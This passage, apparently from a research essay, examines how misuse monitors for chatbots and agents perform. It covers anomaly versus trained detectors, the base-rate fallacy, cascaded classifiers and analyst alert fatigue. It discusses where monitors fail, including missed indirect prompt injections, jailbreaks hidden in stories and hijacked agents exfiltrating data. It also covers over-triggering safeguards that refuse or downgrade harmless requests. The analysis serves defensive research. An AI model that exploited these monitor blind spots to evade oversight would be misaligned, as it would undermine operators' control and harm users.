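Four pairs in this run are missing from the database. "Open" has another "open" three places later, "read" has "open" two places later, and the new "open" has "open" one place later and "getrlimit" two places later. With L calls and a lookahead of k places, the number of pairs to check is

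k(L − (k + 1)/2)

which here gives 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The run is therefore 4/18, or 22%, abnormal. Nothing in the calculation refers to any attack.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages covering as many normal uses as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and almost all the new patterns appeared within the first 3,000 calls. The researchers then ran known attacks. With a window of six calls, most of the successful attacks on sendmail produced between 1.5% and 4.2% abnormal pairs, while one produced only 0.3%. The detector had no descriptions of these attacks, so the result is evidence that anomaly detection can find new attacks.

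The same experiment shows the main weakness. Forrest and colleagues set up two accounts that forwarded their mail to each other in an endless loop, a mistake rather than an attack. The loop scored 1.8%, higher than two of the attack runs, so a threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss some attacks altogether. A privileged program's calls don't change when an intruder grabs a file from it before it restricts access to the file, or when an intruder logs in to someone else's account.

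The study did not measure false alarms in daily use, because Forrest and colleagues made up the normal messages themselves. Inoue and Somayaji later tested the method in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (2007), using real logs from named, a program that translates internet names into addresses. They trained it on 21 days of logs and tested it on the next 12. With a window of six calls, it raised 0.26 false alarms a day (about one every four days). A stricter version, which accepted only complete six-call sequences from the training data, raised 9.07 a day.

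The difference comes from how much each version generalises. From the same training logs, the pair method accepted about 9.4 million different sequences as normal, compared with 958 for the strict version. This tolerance prevents false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive to some attacks. Longer windows restored some of that sensitivity but also caused more false alarms.

### The argument against anomaly detection

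Sommer and Paxson began by noting that almost all deployed systems were still signature-based, more than twenty years after Denning's model. Machine learning had meanwhile done well in many other fields, so they asked what was different about intrusion detection.

Their answer was that machine learning is much better at finding similarities to earlier examples than at finding things that do not belong. A classifier that has seen many examples of two classes needs only to learn what separates them. An anomaly detector sees only one class and has to draw a boundary around it without any examples from the other side. *Considerations and Pitfalls for Conducting Intrusion Detection Research* (Paxson, 2007), a talk that credits Sommer with the point, says that the stakes differ too. Classical machine learning mostly deals with common cases in which mistakes do little harm. An intrusion detector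 has to find outliers, and each mistake either lets in an attacker or wastes an analyst's time.

A system that learns only from normal data needs a nearly perfect model of normality, because it will flag every harmless activity that the model leaves out. Such a system relies on the closed-world assumption, which holds that anything not covered by the known examples belongs to the other class. The assumption works well for a railway timetable. If the timetable does not list a train at 3:15, there is no train at 3:15. But a month of network traffic is not a complete list of harmless traffic. Paxson's talk covers about 40 kinds of oddity, which he called "crud", that turned up some 155,000 times in one day at his institute. They included web addresses with a stray percent sign at the end and mail servers that sent commands only a client should send. A detector that treats strangeness as a sign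 of attack would have raised a great many false alarms that day.

Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is best used to find variants of known attacks. They also listed problems with using it to find unusual behaviour: errors have serious consequences, anomalies are hard to turn into explanations an analyst can use, network traffic varies widely, and sound evaluation is difficult.

I find the closed-world step more convincing than the evidence from deployment.

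The evidence from deployment is weaker because companies may prefer signatures for other reasons, such as alarms that are easier to explain. The claim about similarity also needs qualifying, because distance from normal use is a measure of similarity too, and is no harder to calculate than closeness to an attack. The difficulty is the lack of examples from outside normal use. Even a classifier trained on both classes gives a nearly arbitrary score to a message far from all its examples. The argument is therefore a good reason to use learning for variants of known attacks, but it does not offer another way to find attacks that resemble nothing seen before.

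The closed-world assumption is also less of a problem when normal behaviour is narrow. Forrest and colleagues chose privileged system programs partly because they do a limited range of things. Rimmer and colleagues give another example, in which the Zeek detector found attacks by detecting unusual characters in the parameters of web requests. A parameter that normally holds a customer number has far fewer harmless forms than a whole network's traffic.

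Rimmer and colleagues, like many researchers, still regard anomaly detection as indispensable because attacks keep changing. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as a central direction of research for the same reason, but warns of more false positives when harmless behaviour changes. This basic trade-off between detecting new attacks and avoiding false positives has barely changed since the 1990s. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns of another risk, that a system will learn to treat an attack as normal if one is under way during training.

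### What security products do now

Some security companies have since added learning to their signature systems, much as Sommer and Paxson recommended. In 2024, Cisco released SnortML, a neural network for Snort that learns from both attacks and normal samples. Its first target was SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form or address so that the site's database runs them. SnortML reads the parameters of a web request as a sequence of bytes and returns the probability that they contain an attack. Stultz said the aim was to cover attacks "like those we had seen before" but aimed at different applications or parameters.

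SnortML's classifiers run in parallel with signature matching and do not replace it, according to Cisco's *Detecting Zero Days with SnortML*. Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026) says that SnortML catches new variants within known classes of vulnerability. This is narrower than Cisco's title could suggest, since a zero-day is any attack on a flaw for which defenders have no fix or signature yet. Cisco has extended the product one class at a time, with models for command injection, where the attacker's text runs as a system command, and cross-site scripting, where it runs as code in another visitor's browser.

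Cisco also uses it cautiously. Its product documentation, *SnortML*, lists the rule as on by default in the "Maximum Detection" policy and explains how to enable it in others. The rule also adds a delay, which Stack Overflow puts at 350 microseconds, on a system that may have only a few hundred microseconds for each packet.

Unit 42 took a similar approach, training models on real zero-day attacks and harmless traffic to detect SQL injection and remote code execution. Both companies are describing their own products, so their accounts are better evidence of what they chose to build than of how well it works. They are also only two companies. But both chose to train on attacks as well as normal traffic, even when they aimed to catch new attacks.

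### Are conversations more like spam?

Sommer and Paxson gave spam filtering as one example of successful machine learning. A spam filter has plenty of spam and legitimate mail to learn from, because people mark some messages as junk and keep others. New spam also tends to resemble old spam, since it usually advertises something.

A conversation monitor can learn from both classes too, and most of the embedding classifiers in the previous section do. Labels are harder to get, though. People who receive spam have a reason to report it, but the person who sees a chatbot's harmful answer is often the one who asked for it, so the operator has to find examples by other means, such as human review or attacks by its own testers. Language models can now do much of the labelling, as they did for the million passages Alfano and colleagues used, so getting labels is easier than it would have been in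 2010.

Even with plenty of labels, classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a public detector trained on prompt injections missed every plainly harmful request and 92% of indirect injections, which reach the model through a document or email instead of the user's message. Ahmed and colleagues' classifier did better on some attack families outside its training data, but needed a much lower threshold for one of them. People who favour anomaly detection can reasonably cite results like these, because a classifier trained on one kind of misuse may be of little use against another.

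Pretrained embeddings could strengthen the case for looking for unusual behaviour. Forrest's detector had to learn everything about normal behaviour from the program it monitored, while an embedding model has already learned from a huge amount of text. Two harmless requests for help with a wedding speech should have similar embeddings even if they share few words, so a monitor may need far fewer examples to cover ordinary use. But if embeddings reflect topic better than purpose, a harmful request on a common topic could look normal, and a harmless one on a rare topic could look suspicious.

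### A detector that learns only from safe use

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders who list known attacks will always be behind, and that it is better to learn what safe use looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe texts, mostly from public collections of instructions for language models, and uses no harmful examples.

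Three embedding models each turn a text into a vector of length 1. For each embedding model, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference text, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the reference texts. It also draws a ball around each new text, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the new texts being tested with it. With m reference texts, T3 then calculates four numbers for each new text:

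- **Precision** is 1 if the new text lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by km.
- **Recall** is the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's own ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

(Precision and recall have other meanings elsewhere in this subject.) The three embedding models give twelve numbers in total. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of safe texts and gives a high score to any text with an unusual combination. Ganguly and colleagues tried two standard methods for this step. One, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the safe examples.

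They report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts. The results for the version with the one-class support vector machine vary enormously:

| Source of harmful texts | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| PolyGuard (policy violations about code) | 0.995 | 1.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
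| AdvBench (blunt harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| XSTest (prompts near the line between safe and unsafe) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

T3 does best on insults and on violations in specialised fields. It does much worse on several sets of harmful requests, which are closer to what a misuse monitor has to find. On OffensEval, Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, flagged 51.7% of safe texts. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 reduced false positives 37-fold there, but they compare it with a safety model that flagged 75.2%, which they call the best alternative. On Civil Comments, Perspective flagged 14.1% of safe texts, slightly fewer than T3. On HarmBench, one version of Llama Guard flagged 36%, compared with T3's 58.5%.

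The safe test texts probably inflate T3's scores. They came from the same collections as its training texts, while the harmful ones came from other datasets. Some of the score may therefore come from telling the collections apart, as with the classifier of Ahmed and colleagues. For example, the test on violations about code did not include harmless coding questions from a new source, so it cannot show whether T3 would flag them too. The same problem affects the multilingual tests, where T3 had almost the same AUROC in every language. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in all of them, but T3 would get the same result if it were detecting unfamiliar data.

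One test did use safe prompts designed to look harmful, from a collection called OR-Bench. T3 had an AUROC of 0.934, and at 95% detection it flagged 25.2% of the safe prompts, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard. However, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result suggests that an operator can teach T3 about a known kind of harmless but unusual prompt. The test did not measure how T3 would treat a kind missing from its training data.

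### Why the rest of the batch matters

Another problem is that recall and coverage depend on the other new texts in the batch. If a batch contains thousands of similar insults, the nearest neighbours of each insult are other insults, so its ball is small and may contain no safe reference texts. T3 can then detect the insult easily.

Suppose a batch of n texts contains just one harmful message. Its k nearest neighbours are all harmless, so its ball must be large enough to reach them. If the harmless messages resemble the reference texts, a ball that contains a share k/n of the batch will, on average, also contain about k/n of the reference texts. This share is the same recall that Ganguly and colleagues derive for a safe text. Coverage depends on the same ball, so it is no more helpful. The two measures therefore add almost nothing for a lone attack, however far the message is from normal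 use.

The remaining two measures still work, because they compare the message only with the reference texts. Ganguly and colleagues tested a version of T3 that used only these two. Its AUROC was between 0.949 and 0.967, but its false positive rate at 95% detection was between 21% and 35%, compared with at most 1.6% for the full system in the same tests. The higher false positive rates are probably a better guide to how T3 would perform on a service where misuse is rare. The full system could still be useful against a campaign in which many accounts send similar harmful messages at about the same time.

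### Do embeddings rescue anomaly detection?

Ganguly and colleagues also ran older anomaly detectors on pretrained embeddings, which tests more directly whether embeddings solve the problem. When set to catch 95% of toxic or hateful texts, most of these detectors also flagged over 90% of safe texts. A method based on distance to the nearest safe examples, much like the distance rule in the previous section, had an AUROC of about 0.8 on most of these tests. On AdvBench, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, because the harmful instructions tended to be closer to the training examples than other safe texts were. We would expect this if the embedding mostly captures that a text is a clear, ordinary-sounding instruction.

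Larger embedding models did not obviously help. In the OffensEval test, the T3 version in the table flagged 41% of safe texts with an embedding model of 4 billion parameters, but 2.0% with the three smaller models. Ganguly and colleagues rightly present this experiment as evidence that T3 keeps its lead over older methods, but it also shows that the low false positive rates depend on the choice of embeddings.

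On the available figures, classifiers trained on both harmful and harmless examples clearly do better. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* reports that a classifier on adapted embeddings had an AUROC of 0.987 on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and 0.894 on BeaverTails, another safety dataset. T3's best results were 0.888 on the test portion of WildGuardMix and 0.728 on BeaverTails. The tests were set up differently, so the gaps are only a rough guide.

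Embeddings seem to reduce the number of safe examples needed. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with only 1,000. Embeddings also work very well when the permitted topic is narrow. When Ganguly and colleagues treated mathematics problems as normal and subjects such as cooking and philosophy as abnormal, nearly all the methods performed extremely well, including the older ones. A company that runs a mathematics tutor could use such a detector with few worries about the closed-world assumption, because it may want to turn away questions about cooking even if they are harmless. A general chatbot has no comparable boundary, because people ask it about cooking, grief, tax law and the novels they are writing, and almost all of these questions are legitimate.

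At the other extreme, T3 and all the other methods did about as well as chance on pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had preferred one answer. The preferred answers served as the safe examples, but they also contained toxic text, and the two answers in a pair sometimes differed by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection works when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions and fails when they overlap. They propose using it as a fast screen and sending borderline cases to a system that can reason about intent.

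Newer anomaly detectors use the model's activations instead of a separate embedding. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) represents each prompt as a trajectory and trains an isolation forest only on harmless trajectories. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. The threshold comes from the scores of the same harmless data, so the false positive rate will be higher in live traffic if people use the service in ways the data did not cover.

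*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) narrows the problem by trying to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. Its detector, FrameShield, learns the usual framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts, then measures how much of a new prompt's framing it cannot reconstruct from those patterns. This is a sensible way to look for jailbreaks, which often hide a harmful goal in an elaborate story, but harmless prompts from novelists can contain elaborate stories too. A second version also uses some harmful prompts to choose which layer of the model to read, and it is more accurate in most cases, so even a detector designed around normal use can benefit from examples of attacks.

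In 1996, Forrest and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches. The immune system keeps memory cells for germs it has met, and they proposed that a computer could likewise store signatures of known intrusions alongside its model of normal behaviour. For a general chatbot, the evidence favours relying mainly on the trained classifier and using the anomaly score mostly to find strange conversations worth examining. If one is a new kind of attack, the operator can label it and add it to the classifier's training data.

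## How many alarms are false when misuse is rare?

A monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) depends heavily on how rare attacks are, whether the monitor looks for known attacks or for unusual behaviour. People who judge an alarm only by the detector's quality commit the base-rate fallacy and usually trust the alarm far too much.

### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson explains the fallacy with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people (1%) also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick (99 out of 10,098).

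The general formula comes from counting alarms in the same way. Write I for an intrusion, ¬I for harmless activity and A for an alarm. Real alarms make up a share P(I) × P(A|I) of all items, and false alarms a share P(¬I) × P(A|¬I). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P(I|A) = P(I) P(A|I) / [P(I) P(A|I) + P(¬I) P(A|¬I)]

This is Bayes' theorem. P(I) is the base rate, P(A|I) the detection rate and P(A|¬I) the false positive rate.

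At the small site that Axelsson imagined, two intrusions a day each touch ten of a million log records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives

P(I|A) = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001)

which is about two thirds, or 66% in his rounding. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Grouping the records into 100,000 events of ten records each makes this easy to see. The detector then raises about 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones.

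Dividing real alarms by false ones shows why the false positive rate matters so much more than the detection rate:

real alarms / false alarms = [P(I) / P(¬I)] × [P(A|I) / P(A|¬I)]

Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100%, the maximum, improves the ratio of true to false alarms by a factor of 1.4. Reducing the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 improves it by a factor of 100. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be roughly as low as the base rate times the detection rate.

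Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore alarms if too few of them were real. In published tests, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times his limit, while the best signature-based system came close to meeting it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), an earlier version of the argument, warns designers against including any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity. Axelsson did not expect the problem to go away, because faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in attacks.

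### An invented chatbot

The same calculation works for conversations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them are harmful, and its monitor detects 90 of the harmful ones.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |

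A false positive rate of 0.1% produces 111 false alarms for every real one, even though the rate sounds excellent. Accuracy is even more misleading, since a monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 99.999% of these conversations correctly.

Which row applies depends on what the harmless conversations look like. Alfano and colleagues calibrated the 5% setting of Iris Cyber Probe on deliberately challenging conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. For the invented chatbot, that rate would still mean about 56,000 false alarms a day and, if the probe detected 90% of misuse, a precision of 0.16%.

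It is also hard to show that a false positive rate is low enough. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of m harmless items. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest sample that can certify a false positive rate of at most α, with a chance δ of being wrong:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the operator needs 59 independent harmless items. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to certify even 10%, so under its rules the monitor could not set a threshold. To certify a rate of 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 harmless conversations. In the test on coding sessions, one text monitor flagged none of the 3,217 harmless sessions, but Alfano and colleagues note that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%. At that rate, the invented chatbot's monitor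 would raise 12,000 false alarms a day.

### Precision on test sets

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

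Abbasi and colleagues then measured the effect on detectors for agents hijacked by indirect prompt injection. One detector, a logistic regression on the agent's use of tools, had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, about 80% of its alarms would be real. That share, the detector's precision, would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% were. A second detector caught fewer attacks (68.2%) but flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions, so its precision at the 2% attack rate was 23.8%, about three times that of the first.

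Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The first detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. Two services with equally rare misuse could therefore get quite different precision from the same monitor.

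Language models that judge text have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to look for several kinds of manipulation in other models' answers, and found that GPT-4.1's precision fell sharply when only 5% of the answers contained any manipulation.

### What providers have published

Base rates for misuse are hard to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports base rates for users in distress, which is a different problem but also requires finding rare conversations.

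| Possible sign of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.) OpenAI makes the same comparison with a rare disease as Axelsson, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers a lot. The reason is that the flag rate r mixes real and false alarms. If the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, the base rate is

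π = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector with a 90% detection rate flags 0.06% of messages. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, the base rate of misuse is about 0.011%. If the false positive rate is really 0.055%, the base rate is about half that.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched real chats for users who were hostile to a chatbot or tried to coerce it, including with jailbreaks. A word list and a harassment detector together flagged 3.00% of users' messages. The flags were then checked, and correcting for their precision lowered the estimated share of such messages to 0.90%. Only 8.1% of the flags from the harassment detector alone were correct, as were 1.3% of those from the word list's hate category.

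*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports flag rates for Anthropic's own traffic. A system for detecting queries related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of queries in December 2025, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. For any assumed base rate, the flag rate limits precision, the share of flags that are correct. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of flags at the 0.05% rate could be correct, even if the system caught every harmful query.

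### Messages, conversations and accounts

False alarms add up over the messages of a conversation just as they do over its pieces. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 messages is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2%

The invented chatbot would then have about 200,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. An error rate of 5% per message would cause false alarms in 40% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 64% of those with 20.

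Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. A novelist who asks about poisons in one message will probably do so in the next, so false alarms tend to cluster. Gao points out that unless we know how the errors are related, we can say only that the false alarm rate for a conversation of n messages is between p and np, where p is the rate per message. In the example, that range is 0.1% to 2%. Testing more individual messages cannot narrow it, so the operator has to measure whole conversations.

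The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. In OpenAI's figures, possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users. Axelsson avoided this difficulty by using a fixed unit of ten log records, but acknowledged that different detectors and attacks would need different units. A sensible unit is whatever the operator acts on. If one flag can suspend an account, a harmless user with 50 conversations a month and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in each has almost a 5% chance of suspension every month.

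### Two stages

A second monitor can raise precision by checking whatever the first one flags. Suppose the first monitor flags 95% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones, while the second flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. On the invented chatbot's traffic, the first passes on 95 harmful and about 500,000 harmless conversations. If the two monitors make independent errors, the second then flags about 90 of those harmful conversations and 500 of the harmless ones. Precision is 90 out of 590, or about 15%, compared with 0.02% for the first monitor alone and 0.9% for the second alone.

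The weak point is the assumption of independence. Used alone, the second stage would flag 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If the first stage also flags every one of these, all 10,000 survive both checks and precision is back to 0.9%. The cascade still saves computing power, since the second stage reads only a twentieth of the traffic, but it has not removed any of the second stage's false alarms. In general, the combined false positive rate is

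f = f₁ × f₂|₁

where f₂|₁ is the second stage's false positive rate among the harmless conversations that the first stage has flagged. In the independent case it is 0.1%. With complete overlap it is 2%, twenty times as high. Overlap is likely because both stages read the same conversation, and a security teacher's request for an example of malware may fool both for the same reason.

Figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggest that the errors of successive stages overlap somewhat in practice. In one cascade it describes, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, which would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats if used alone. If the stages' errors were independent, the combined rate would be 0.01%, but the system refused 0.036% of queries in real use. The comparison is rough because the public chats differ from Anthropic's traffic and some of the refusals were presumably correct.

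Stages that use different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that scores from an activation probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers. But the test used attempted jailbreaks, so it is better evidence about which attacks the stages miss than about which harmless conversations they flag.

### When a low precision is acceptable

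Axelsson assumed that every alarm would go to a busy security officer. A chatbot can respond automatically, and some responses do little harm if the alarm is false. If p is the precision, B the benefit of acting on a real alarm and C the cost of acting on a false one, the operator should act when

pB > (1 − p)C

At a precision of 0.9%, the benefit of a correct alarm has to be about 111 times the harm of a false one. That may be easy to achieve if the monitor prevents a serious cyberattack and a harmless user only gets a slightly worse answer. It is much harder if the harmless user loses an account.

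Anthropic used a mild response when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When a classifier detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a far higher rate than the 0.05% of queries mentioned earlier, though the two systems cover different topics and one rate counts sessions while the other counts queries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so the low precision was partly deliberate.

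Even a mild response has drawbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks. Developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had turned on the switch to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly to help people with everyday questions about health and biology. The company evidently thought the original false alarms caused its users too much trouble.

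Another reply to Axelsson's argument is that the base rate varies, so the operator can look where misuse is more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against impersonation. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but only about 8% if 0.1% are. Checking only at important decision points, such as before a payment, can raise the base rate. An agent's monitor could similarly run before the agent sends data to an outside address.

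Selecting conversations by topic may help less. Suppose 100,000 of the invented chatbot's daily conversations are about hacking, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If the monitor detects 90% of those 80 and its false positive rate stays at 0.1%, it raises 72 real alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 42%. But the monitor is most likely to raise false alarms on harmless conversations about hacking. If half of its original 10,000 false alarms came from this group, precision would be only 1.4%. Selecting by topic is a first stage of monitoring, so it has the same problem of overlapping errors.

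An account's history may be more useful because it adds information from outside the conversation. If 1% of conversations from accounts with a confirmed violation are harmful, and a monitor has 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate, then 90% of its alarms on those conversations are correct. Account history does not help with new accounts, and an attacker can open another one.

### Waiting for a second signal

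A monitor can also wait for more than one suspicious request before raising an alarm. Suppose each session has five requests and one session in 100,000 is an attack. The monitor flags each request in an attack with 60% probability and each harmless request with 0.1% probability.

| Rule | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one flag | 99% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
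| Act on two flags | 91% | 0.001% | 48% |

Requiring a second flag greatly improves precision with a small loss of detection, but only if false alarms are independent. Suppose instead that one harmless session in 1,000 comes from someone doing legitimate security work, and that the monitor flags half of that person's requests. Other harmless users get few enough false alarms that the overall rate per request is still 0.1%. Then 81% of the security workers' sessions receive at least two flags, and the precision of the two-flag rule falls from 48% to about 1%. Repeated flags are strong evidence that a user is unusual, but the reason may be their job rather than misuse.

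*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proposes a more gradual rule that combines the strength and persistence of suspicious patterns in a conversation. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations. One suspicious message among harmless ones was not enough to trigger a block. The rule missed 39 attacks that used only one kind of weak signal and did not repeat it often enough.

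The paper presents the resulting precision of 81.5% as good enough for production use, but attacks made up 5.5% of the test set. With the same detection and false positive rates, precision would be about 7% if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, and less than 0.1% if one in 100,000 were.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the response to an alarm as a sequence of decisions and derives the best waiting time before acting. The optimal policy is hard to use in many settings, so the paper also derives a simpler one based only on the near future. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common alternatives, including "m-strike" rules, which act after a fixed number of signals.

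Waiting requires the operator to keep records. Anthropic retains all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI has worked on a related problem with "safety summaries". These are meant to help ChatGPT recognise signs of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time.

Waiting for a second flag before acting can allow harm in the meantime. An attacker who needs only one answer will never trigger a two-flag rule, and an agent may have sent stolen data by the time a second flag appears. To reduce this risk, an operator can respond mildly to the first flag, for example by switching to a weaker model or pausing the agent before it sends anything, and suspend the account only when there is more evidence.

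## What happens to the people who read the alarms?

Software can handle many alarms by itself, but an operator usually wants a person to look before suspending an account or calling the police. In computer security, analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) do this work. The SOC is the team that watches an organisation's systems, often around the clock. Studies of these analysts give a good idea of how reading a steady flow of mostly false alarms affects people.

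### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and judgement that comes from handling too many alarms, most of them false. An analyst who keeps finding nothing behind alarms comes to expect nothing, spends less time on each one, and eventually dismisses a real one or never opens it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines alert fatigue through measurable quantities, including the share of alarms on which nobody reaches a decision and the share of harmless alarms that analysts wrongly label malicious (their false positive rate). A centre has alert fatigue when one of these, or a fall in the quality of decisions, exceeds what it can tolerate. This definition usefully treats the analyst as a second detector with errors of its own, but it doesn't separate fatigue from understaffing, since a fresh and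 careful team will also leave alarms unread if it is too small.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor on the previous section's invented chatbot raises about 10,000 false alarms and 90 real ones a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 840 hours, which would require 105 people on eight-hour shifts. Each person would read 96 alarms a day, and on average fewer than one would be real.

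The usual cautionary example is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector found the thieves' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. According to the paper, most centres avoid automatic action because false alarms have eroded trust in the tools. It suggests that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical for the same reason, though this is a guess.

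### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 analysts and then interviewed 21 people in seven centres. In the survey, 14 analysts agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Some worked in large companies where fewer than 20 analysts received over 100,000 alerts a day. The 99% in the study's title is one interviewee's impression, not a measured rate. The same interviewee added, "but we still have to look at them". Two survey respondents gave very different estimates of how many alerts were real, one in 100 and 50 in 200.

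The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for both false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, and benign triggers, where the activity matches the rule exactly but has a legitimate purpose. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, because DROP TABLE is also a command that deletes data. The analysts could not switch the rule off, since real attacks use the same words.

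Interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem, perhaps because they did not count benign triggers. Conversation monitors have benign triggers too. The security teacher's request for an example of malware is one, because the text really is about malware. Recognizing the topic more accurately will not prevent this alarm, but knowing who is asking might.

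Incentives can make the work worse. Some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick checks. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks fear missing something, so they pass doubtful alarms on to the customer, who then has to read them.

### Right answers without reasons

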